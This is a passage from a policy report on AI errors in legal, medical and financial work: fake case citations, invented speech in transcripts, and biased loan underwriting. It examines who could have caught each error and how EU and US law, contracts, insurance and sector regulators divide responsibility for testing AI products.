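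The database is much less useful for identifying which products failed. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers don't name the tool. Among the 117 that do, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. So specialist products do fail in court, but these counts don't show whether they fail more or less often than general chatbots.

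Charlotin logged 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. That would be evidence of transfer, since much of the improvement would have reached law firms without any work on their part. But the counts for the latest quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Courts can also take months to rule on a filing, so some of the 2026 decisions concern work done with older models.

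### Enforcement and complaints in finance

Finance has nothing comparable to Charlotin's list, only a few enforcement cases. In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the savings app Hello Digit $2.7 million because its algorithm had overdrawn some customers' bank accounts by moving too much money out of them. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its underwriting model. None of these cases is about a foundation model, and the SEC fines were not for faulty decisions.

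Complaints are even harder to use. The bureau received about three million in 2024, mostly about credit reports. Its complaint form doesn't ask whether AI was involved, and customers usually wouldn't know. The number of enforcement cases also depends on politics, so a fall doesn't show that lenders' software has improved. For example, the bureau dropped many pending cases in 2025 after a change of leadership.

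### Why counts aren't rates

Suppose doctors use an AI product 100,000 times in a year and file 100 error reports. The next year, they use it 500,000 times and file 300. Reports would have tripled, but reports per 1,000 uses would have fallen by 40%, from 1 to 0.6.

Even the 40% drop doesn't show that the product became safer, because doctors may have changed how often they report errors. Suppose they reported one error in 10 during the first year, when the product was new and they were watching it closely, but only one in 25 during the second. The 100 reports in the first year would then represent 1,000 errors, or 1% of uses, and the 300 in the second would represent 7,500 errors, or 1.5% of uses. The error rate would have risen by half even though reports per use fell by 40%.

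Calculating an error rate from a count of reported errors requires knowing how often people used the product and what share of its errors they reported. Developers and application builders can often estimate usage, but finding the share reported requires someone to audit a random sample, as Fox and colleagues did with scribe notes.

Invented citations are probably much more likely to be reported than most other errors. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. The opposing lawyer gains from checking, the judge has authority to demand an explanation, and the court then publishes what happened. Even so, an unknown number of invented citations go undetected.

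A clinical error has none of these advantages. Doctors may disagree about whether a note is wrong. The patient seldom reads it, medical records are confidential, and a patient who gets worse might have done so without the error. A doctor who deletes a wrong dose protects the patient but leaves no public record of the error.

Even the borrower may not notice a credit error, because they see only their own decision and can't compare it with a neighbour's. For most loans other than mortgages, American lenders aren't generally allowed to ask about an applicant's race, so they have to estimate it from surnames and addresses before they can test for racial bias. A regulator looking for that bias has to get the lender's data and make the same kind of estimate.

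The legal record is only good for tracking one kind of mistake, though, which is citing cases that don't exist. Hicks points out that AI can also cite a real case for something the court didn't decide, rely on a ruling that a higher court has set aside, or give up an argument the client needed. A tool that looks up citations catches none of these. Mistakes in contracts and private advice may never come before a judge. If lawyers now check that their cases exist and do little else, Charlotin's count could keep falling while more serious errors continue.

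### Who could have caught the error

A count of incidents can't show where in the chain a check failed, so it helps to examine individual cases. Three well-documented ones lead to quite different answers.

#### Fake cases in Mata v. Avianca

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. They had used ChatGPT for research because their firm's subscription gave them only limited access to federal cases. At least six of the cases they cited didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the two lawyers produced copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

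OpenAI could have made invented citations rarer, as it later did, but it could not have known that this answer would end up in court. No application builder was involved who could have added a check. The firm could have paid for a better subscription or banned unchecked citations. Either lawyer could have caught the error easily by looking for the cases in a law library before signing the brief, as their professional duty requires. The opposing side caught it after the brief was filed.

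A specialist product makes this kind of error less likely but doesn't eliminate it. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The AI Incident Database lists the case under false quotations. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

A deployer's precautions don't always prevent errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing were false. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but left in the inaccurate account of the cases. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and this lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

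#### Invented speech in medical transcripts

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for anyone to download. In 2024 researchers led by Allison Koenecke at Cornell University reported that about 1% of the Whisper transcripts they tested contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said in the recording. The Associated Press then reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper.

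OpenAI was best placed to fix the fault in Whisper itself, and it had warned against using the model in high-risk settings. But a developer can't see what a model does when other companies run it on their own computers. Nabla knew about the problem and had adapted Whisper to medical speech. It could test its product for invented phrases using recordings with long pauses, where Whisper was more likely to produce them.

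A hospital could have done the same with staged consultations before it bought the scribe. After that, it had much less chance, because Nabla's product deleted the original audio to protect patients' data, so nobody could compare a suspicious transcript with what people had said. That left the doctor, who had heard the conversation, as the last check. A doctor would probably notice an invented drug but might miss an invented detail about when the pain began.

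The Associated Press did not identify any patient who had been harmed, and harm would be hard to establish because the audio is gone. This shows how a product's design can determine whether its errors ever appear in a record.

#### Earnest's underwriting model

The Massachusetts attorney general alleged that Earnest's student loan model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or offered worse terms. The attorney general also alleged that the lender had failed to test its models for such effects. Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

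Earnest was both the application builder and the deployer, and it had all the data. It could have estimated applicants' race, compared outcomes by race and then tested the model without the college default rate. A loan officer reviewing applications one at a time would have seen a plausible reason for each decision but no pattern. No foundation model was involved, so safety work by OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't have helped. A lender that builds a similar system on one of those companies' models today would still need to make the same comparison.

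In the first case, the professional could have caught the error in minutes. In the Earnest case, only someone with access to thousands of decisions could have found the problem, and finding the medical fault required a test with the original audio. Telling professionals to check the output is therefore a much better safeguard against fake citations than against biased lending.

### Missing tests and investment

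Incident records rarely list what testing a product had before it failed. Recalls are a partial exception because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device. Lee and colleagues found that 78% of recalled devices from established public companies lacked clinical validation. That figure alone doesn't show a link between missing validation and recalls, because the share could be just as high among similar devices that weren't recalled. The study is useful because it makes the comparison across all 950 devices.

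Earnest's case points more directly to missing domain evaluation, since the attorney general named the test that the lender hadn't run. But regulators choose cases where they expect to find something wrong, so a handful of such cases can show that some companies skip important tests, but not how many do.

These records are even weaker evidence of a link to investment, because none of them includes how much money a product's builder had raised or spent on testing. We also can't simply compare totals over time, because use of AI, press interest and investment have all grown together. Recorded American court cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, while investment in foundation models grew. But more lawyers were also using AI, and Charlotin had begun to look for the cases.

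More recently, funding for OpenAI and Anthropic soared in 2026, while the number of invented-citation cases fell in both the second and third quarters. Concentrated investment may make legal work somewhat safer by paying for better models, but the case counts are not enough to show this, for the same reasons that they are not enough to show the reverse.

The recall data come closest to a usable test because they identify each product and its maker. Researchers could add the maker's funding, the number of units in use and the date of each validation study, then check whether companies that were short of money tested less and had more recalls. With 43 to 60 recalled devices, such a study could detect only a large effect. It would also cover few products built on foundation models, at least until ECRI's network or a similar one has collected several years of reports on scribes and chatbots.

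## Who is responsible under general AI law and contracts

Massachusetts faulted the lender Earnest for not running a test. When a product has a developer, an application builder and a deployer, each can assume that testing is someone else's job. General AI laws assign some of that work in advance. Liability law determines who pays after something goes wrong, and contracts let companies pass much of that cost to one another.

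The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, divides responsibility in the most detail. It calls a foundation model developer the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. It calls the company that puts a finished product on the market, usually the application builder, the "provider" of an AI system.

### What developers owe the companies that build on their models

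Since August 2025, *Article 53* (European Commission website) has required developers to record how they trained and tested a model and what the tests found, and to give that record to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, on request. They must also give application builders enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. *Annex XII* (Future of Life Institute website) lists the minimum information builders must receive, which includes the model's intended tasks, its usage policy and the type of data used to develop it, but not its error rates on medical or financial work.

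*Article 55*, on the same institute's website, also requires developers of the most capable models to run evaluations, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, and to reduce "systemic risks". The definition of these risks mentions public health, so one could argue that it covers a model that garbles doses in thousands of hospitals. But the code of practice that most large developers have signed concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Enforcement seems to have the same focus. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents and about whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

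An application builder that fine-tunes a model rarely takes over these duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the builder does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses the yardstick for this, which is a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took $300 million of computing, a scribe company would have to spend about $100 million on fine-tuning to reach that level.

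### Two products on one model

Suppose two start-ups build on the same model. One sells banks a tool that reads people's bank statements and scores their creditworthiness. The other sells hospitals a tool that reads a patient's chart and recommends a drug dose.

The credit tool is "high-risk" because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals, except to detect fraud (Future of Life Institute's copy of the text). Its builder must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, design for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* adds that the builder needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before it sells the product. For credit scoring, the builder can do that check itself.

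Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a credit-scoring tool remains high-risk even if a loan officer approves each score or the tool is split into modules that look harmless separately. A general banking assistant that includes credit scoring is high-risk as a whole, according to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*. A tool that scores only companies is not on the high-risk list, even if it also assesses an owner who is backing the company's loan.

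The dosing tool is also high-risk, but for a different reason. An AI product is high-risk if it is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, and the product rules require an outside body to approve it. The difference matters for domain evaluation because someone other than the seller examines the evidence.

| Product | High-risk? | Who checks it before sale | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
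| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes | The builder | 2 December 2027 |
| Dosing tool that needs outside approval as a medical device | Yes | An outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Legal research tool for judges | Usually | The builder | 2 December 2027 |
| Legal research tool for law firms | Usually not | Nobody, under these rules | None |
| Scribe that isn't a medical device | Usually not | Nobody, under these rules | None |

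The last two rows include some of the most widely used products in law and medicine. A scribe that writes "continue" instead of "stop" could harm a patient as badly as a faulty dosing tool, but the Act classifies products by intended purpose, and drafting a note isn't a listed purpose.

Duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Without these standards, a builder has to decide for itself what error rate is "appropriate" for a credit tool.

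Two further provisions could weaken the medical duties. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission lift requirements that device law already covers equally well, and gives it until August 2027 to specify which ones. Products already on the market when the duties begin stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a change, which would give vendors a reason to keep an old model longer than is good for patients.

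### What a bank or hospital must do

*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the deployer of a high-risk product to follow the builder's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the product, keep its logs for at least six months and monitor how it works. A hospital that has reason to think a dosing tool is dangerous must stop using it and tell the builder and the authorities. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

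None of this obliges a hospital to test the tool on its own patients before switching it on. The hospital must make sure its input data are relevant and representative, but this requires much less than a local evaluation would. Michigan and Emory needed very different alert settings for the same sepsis model, and a hospital could comply with Article 26 without finding out which setting suited it.

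Banks that score individuals must also assess how the product could affect people's fundamental rights. The bank has to state who might be harmed and what it would do about it, which it could do without measuring any of the product's errors. Uuk notes that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until January 2027.

### When the duties move

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that a deployer can take on a provider's duties without doing any development. If a bank buys a general chatbot for its staff and the lending department starts using it to score applicants, the European Commission's *Article 25* treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The bank would also become the provider if it put its own name on someone else's high-risk product or substantially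 modified one.

The chatbot's original maker is then no longer responsible for that use, but it must help the bank. Since the 2026 amendments, that help means handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the bank access for testing. The maker does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk one.

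That exception gives a developer a reason to prohibit high-risk uses in writing, even while its salespeople market the product to banks. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a product marketed as suitable for almost anything would itself be high-risk, even if its terms of service prohibited high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) notes that many developers advertise uses such as recruitment and legal research. Hogan Lovells calls the Commission's reading "a very significant expansion" of the rules. If the final version keeps that reading, developers could not advertise to banks and also avoid the duties that come with banking uses.

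Start-ups that use a model through an API depend on another paragraph of Article 25, which requires a written agreement with the developer about information and technical access but leaves the details to the two companies. A large scribe vendor might negotiate advance notice of every model change, while a start-up paying the list price will probably get the standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. In June 2026 it was still drafting guidelines on how to divide these responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

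A duty to share information helps only when the supplier knows about the risk. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers don't notice some risks and keep others confidential. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents make this problem worse because they take many steps without supervision, which widens the gaps between what developers, builders and deployers know.

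### State laws in America

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping control. The definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as the same faulty AI scribe harming one patient at each of a thousand hospitals.

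Colorado tried to regulate products used in specific sectors instead. Its 2024 law covered AI that substantially influences "consequential" decisions, including those about loans, healthcare, insurance and legal services. Builders and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers would have had to write yearly impact assessments. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement applies from January 2027 and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires builders to document their products and requires deployers to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer a human review.

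Refused borrowers may learn more under the new version, and some will discover mistakes that way. But a person who sees only their own refusal can't detect a pattern like the one Massachusetts alleged at Earnest. The impact assessments might have revealed such a pattern, at least where the deployer took them seriously.

EU law places its strictest duties on companies that build sector products, which need a conformity assessment before they can sell a high-risk system, while most foundation model developers don't need one. But the rules for foundation model developers are already in force in the EU and California, and lawmakers have postponed or cut back the rules for sector products in the EU and Colorado.

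There are more ordinary explanations for this than foundation models drawing attention away from sectors, though it does look like evidence of that. Concentration makes foundation models easier to regulate, because a law that covers a dozen developers affects few companies and needs few inspectors, while a law that covers every lender and employer in Colorado creates opponents across the state. Sector rules also need detailed standards, which take years to write.

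There is also a principled case for not regulating developers. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models end up broad but shallow, because the uses have little in common except technical features such as model size. Those features are easy to measure but are of little help in judging whether a loan decision is fair. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects. The EU has postponed rules that take roughly this approach.

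### Who pays after an accident

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive, which will apply to products sold after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the company withholds evidence, or the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume part of what the person would otherwise have to prove.

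A patient injured by the dosing tool could sue the start-up that made it, and also the developer if the model was a defective component. The developer can defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the start-up's design or instructions. Neither company can use a contract to escape liability to the patient.

The directive offers much less protection in finance and law. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a borrower who pays too much interest, or a client who loses a case, has to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have helped them, but withdrew it in 2025.

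Even in medicine, it is unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps the principle that information is not a product. A developer will probably argue that a chatbot's medical answer resembles the column, and a patient will argue that software that reliably produces dangerous answers is defective.

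American courts have begun to consider whether a developer is liable for harm caused by a product that another company built with its technology. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI and killed himself. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied technology for the chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was responsible. Google's ties to Character.AI were unusually close, since Character.AI's founders had worked at Google and Google had licensed their technology, so a developer that only sells API access to a scribe company has a better defence.

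In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the maker of hiring software that many employers used. A California judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Workday was liable. The same reasoning might apply to a company whose software rejects loan applicants.

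Many injured people will sue the deployer, because it is the only party they have dealt with. In 2025 a San Diego patient sued the hospital system Sharp HealthCare, alleging that an Abridge scribe had recorded his consultation without his consent. A hospital that loses such a case may be able to recover the money from its vendor, depending on the contract.

Under California law, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that somebody else caused the harm, so the law doesn't settle how the three parties should share the cost.

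### What the contracts say

Developers' usage policies leave it to professionals to check the output of their models. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids using its models for tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review medical, legal and financial output before it reaches the public, and requires the customer to disclose the use of AI. In 2025 Anthropic clarified that these requirements apply to consumer products, not to those sold to businesses, so an AI scribe sold to hospitals would fall outside them.

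Such clauses probably stop some reckless products. But they are a weak substitute for domain evaluation, because they require a person to look at each answer without requiring anyone to measure how often that person misses a mistake. Developers also have few ways to check compliance. OpenAI, for example, can see that a company sends it medical text, but not whether a doctor read the reply.

Standard business terms limit what a developer pays. OpenAI's terms have capped its liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They have also required customers to indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover its losses, if someone sues over a product the customer built. In return, developers commonly promise to defend customers against copyright claims, which is valuable but doesn't help with claims over medical errors such as a wrong dose.

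Suppose a scribe company pays a developer $200,000 a year, and a patient wins $5 million from the scribe company because of a fault in the model. If the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, the scribe company could recover at most $200,000, though a large customer might negotiate a higher cap. If the scribe company had $2 million in the bank, it would go bankrupt, and the patient would receive only part of the award. The developer's incentive to prevent another such fault would then come mostly from its reputation.

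Disclaimers can help a developer in court. In 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist who received the answer had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe what ChatGPT said. A patient with chest pain is in a different position from the journalist, and a disclaimer addressed to a hospital doesn't warn the patient.

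Insurance could create demand for testing, because an insurer that expects to pay for mistakes wants to know how common they are. But some insurers are leaving the market instead. Agent Liability EU's *100 days to August 2* (2026), an anonymous guide, describes general insurers tightening AI exclusions through two standard forms, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, while specialists develop new cover. These American forms became available in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to add them. The broader one removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Both forms modify general business policies, so a doctor's malpractice cover may be unaffected.

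Specialist insurers are more relevant to domain evaluation. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that occur when an AI product performs worse than it did at the start of the policy. Armilla therefore has to test the product first. If hospitals required vendors to carry this kind of insurance, an AI scribe with a poor test result would cost more to sell. The market is still small, and insurers test for losses they would have to pay, which leaves out errors that patients don't notice.

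### When the developer sells the product itself

OpenAI now sells health products to consumers, clinicians and hospitals. Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial firms in 2025 and tools for reviewing contracts in early 2026. A developer that sells products for a specific field can no longer argue that it couldn't foresee their use there. If the product is high-risk, the developer also takes on the application builder's duties under the AI Act. And if a patient sues, the developer can't shift blame to a start-up, because it built the application itself.

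Who supervises a product may also depend on who built the model behind it. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most products that a developer builds on its own model. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists exceptions for law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions, and the text of the law adds medical devices. If OpenAI sold a credit-scoring tool, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a start-up selling an identical tool built on the same model. The AI Office probably understands the model better but may know less about lending than the national authority.

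Some faults should be easier to fix when one company provides both the model and the clinical product. If it sees the product fail, it can retrain the model, change the product around it and test both together. It can also afford more testing than most start-ups. But the same company may then write the test, train the model and sell the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT for Clinicians.

When a model developer also sells products that compete with other companies' products, those companies' products may become less safe. A scribe vendor that finds a weakness in a model would normally want to report it to the developer. If the developer sells a rival scribe, the report helps a competitor, so the vendor may quietly build its own fix instead. This is a guess about how companies will behave, but the incentive is real and grows as developers enter more sectors.

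Developers also disclaim some professional responsibility. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is meant to support medical care, not for diagnosis or treatment. A lawsuit from March 2026 tests how far developers can avoid such responsibility in law. The American arm of the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled, which cost the insurer money to fight. The woman had no lawyer to carry out the professional review that OpenAI's policy assumes.

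### Who should do the evaluating

Making developers responsible for domain evaluation would avoid much duplication. One developer can test a model on drug plans once, for hundreds of products, and only the developer can retrain the model if the result is bad. It also has the most money. But a developer can't test products it has never seen, and a model that handles drug plans well may still fail in a product whose speech recogniser drops the word "don't". A duty to test for every use would also have no natural limit, because people use the same model for many unrelated tasks. A narrower duty would be workable, such as requiring developers to test the uses they advertise and publish the results in enough detail for builders to rely on them.

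The application builder is the most natural party to hold responsible. It decides what the product is for and can refuse to release a version that fails. Its tests also serve all its customers. However, it would be judging its own product, and Epic's first sepsis model did worse in Michigan's test than in Epic's own. Outside bodies can check the builder's evidence, as they do for many medical devices. Many builders are also small, but a company too small to test a dosing tool arguably shouldn't sell one. Builders have a stronger objection when they can't find out that their model has changed, which only the model's developer can fix.

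Deployers are best placed to know how well an AI system works in use, because only a hospital can compare a note with what happened to the patient, and only a bank can compare its loan decisions with later defaults. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers according to what each knows and can prevent. Requiring every deployer to test its systems would be expensive. If 200 hospitals each spent $11,500, as Stanford did on its two models, they would spend $2.3 million in total and mostly learn the same things. Independent hospitals already test less than others, so a uniform duty might lead them to fill in forms instead of testing properly, or to give up useful products.

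Application builders should probably be responsible for showing that their products work, with an outside check where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. Deployers would test only what differs locally, such as alert settings, accents and patient mix, and report failures back. Foundation model developers would have to provide stable versions, warning of changes and an honest list of known faults. These duties have to be substantial, because a weak minimum standard that applies only to the builder can lower safety if the developer responds by doing less.

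The EU's high-risk rules come fairly close to this for credit scoring and dosing tools, but they lack local tests. General AI law leaves nearly all of it to contracts for scribes and legal research, and the stronger party usually writes those contracts.

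## What medical, financial and legal regulators require

Regulators of medicine, banking and law long predate AI, and they could require the tests that general AI law leaves to contracts. In 2026 American regulators revised their main guidance on medical decision software and on bank models, but neither revision covers many of the products built on foundation models. Courts punish lawyers who rely on bad AI tools, though hardly anyone regulates the tools themselves.

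### When medical software needs approval

A hospital can buy AI that the FDA has reviewed and AI that it has never seen, sometimes from the same vendor. The difference is whether the software counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some decision support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

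1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the decision of a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't direct that decision.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The maker normally decides for itself whether its product meets these conditions, and doesn't have to tell the FDA.

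Software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, fails the third condition. But since January 2026, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that weren't in the statute.

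The FDA gives pairs of examples to show where its oversight begins.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still oversees the product |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
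| Drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
| Chooses a treatment path for chronic back pain | Does the same for back pain after an accident |

The maker of an AI model that recommends antibiotics from only symptoms and history needn't show the FDA how often the model picks the wrong one, even though a wrong choice could kill a patient. The FDA reasons that a doctor with enough time can review the basis for the recommendation and reject it, so it still oversees software for urgent decisions. This reasoning makes sense for a tool that cites a guideline the doctor can look up, but less so for one that overlooks something in the chart, because the doctor would have to reread the chart to notice.

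The FDA also recommends that makers of exempt software describe the data the software relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. Those who build applications on foundation models may be unable to do this fully, because the models' developers disclose so little about what went into them.

Software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, though under other policies the FDA does not enforce its device requirements for some of it. How the FDA treats a product depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. That may be one reason OpenAI describes ChatGPT Health as a support for medical care and not as a tool for diagnosis.

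The FDA withdrew a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the first version of the new guidance, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The health secretary can bring exempt software back under device law, but must first invite comments and find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. Evidence for such a finding would be hard to collect because makers of exempt products don't have to report errors.

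If the software is a device, the maker usually needs the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it, though most low-risk devices are exempt. A company that sells a device without the required permission risks a warning letter, seizure of the product or prosecution. Because AI products change often, the FDA lets makers submit a plan for future changes so that they don't need a new application for each one.

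### What hospitals must check

Hospitals have fewer duties than device makers, and one rule that helps them may be removed. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified health records systems have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including its training data and test results. A company that has no test results from outside data can comply by saying so. In December 2025, the federal office that wrote the rule proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider deregulation.

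*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review by Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, still lists the rule among current federal requirements. Repeal would probably do the most harm at hospitals that can't run their own tests, because they have only the vendor's figures.

Since May 2025, civil rights law has also required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. A hospital could do much of this by questioning its vendors, without measuring how a tool affects its own patients.

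The most complete advice on local evaluation is voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit group of health systems and technology companies. The two groups advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a product, check it for bias, monitor it in use and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital faces no penalty for ignoring this advice for now, but that would change if the Joint Commission made following it a condition of accreditation, because Medicare accepts accreditation as proof that a hospital meets federal standards.

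Conteh and colleagues find that American rules are weakest on monitoring after release, fairness, accountability and the capacity of less well-equipped hospitals. They reviewed only 22 studies, but their conclusion about monitoring is consistent with the rules. The FDA examines devices mostly before they are sold, and no federal agency requires a hospital to measure the error rate of its AI scribe.

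England comes closer to requiring this. Its health service has long required both the supplier and the hospital to write a safety case for clinical software, including AI scribes, even if they aren't medical devices. A clinician trained in risk management has to list what could go wrong and how the hospital will control it. The safety case should identify a wrong drug instruction as a hazard, but the hospital can complete it without counting how many notes contain one.

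Britain's medicines regulator is still working out how to test such products. Since 2024 it has run the AI Airlock, in which companies try out ways of gathering evidence under its supervision. One early project involved a language model that drafts summaries of radiology reports. In September 2025 the regulator set up a national commission to recommend new rules for medical AI.

### How American banks came to validate models

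In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management, known as SR 11-7. The agencies asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have each one validated by people who had no part in developing or using it. Validation meant checking that the design was sound, monitoring the model in use and comparing its predictions with what later happened. For a credit model, the comparison shows whether the borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans.

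SR 11-7 was never a law. But examiners could criticise a bank that ignored it, so large banks built whole departments to follow it.

On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the same three parts of validation, but banks no longer face supervisory criticism just for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

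The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Many such products would fall outside it anyway, because it defines a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates, such as credit scores. A tool that summarizes loan files wouldn't meet that definition.

A bank that moves work from a statistical model to a foundation model goes from having detailed regulatory guidance to having general principles. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI is still subject to the risk management that regulators expect of banks in general. Regulators have some reason to wait before writing detailed rules, since rules written for the chatbots of 2024 would fit today's agents badly. But while they wait, banks have the least guidance on the products for which their established methods work worst.

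### What replaced the missing guidance

When the agencies issued the April guidance, they planned to ask banks and others for information about generative AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it has used for AI since an executive order in September. The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could depend on what would happen if a system failed, how much the system can do alone and how closely people oversee it. By that standard, a simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are a more sensible basis for controls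 than technical sophistication, which is a poor guide to who could get hurt.

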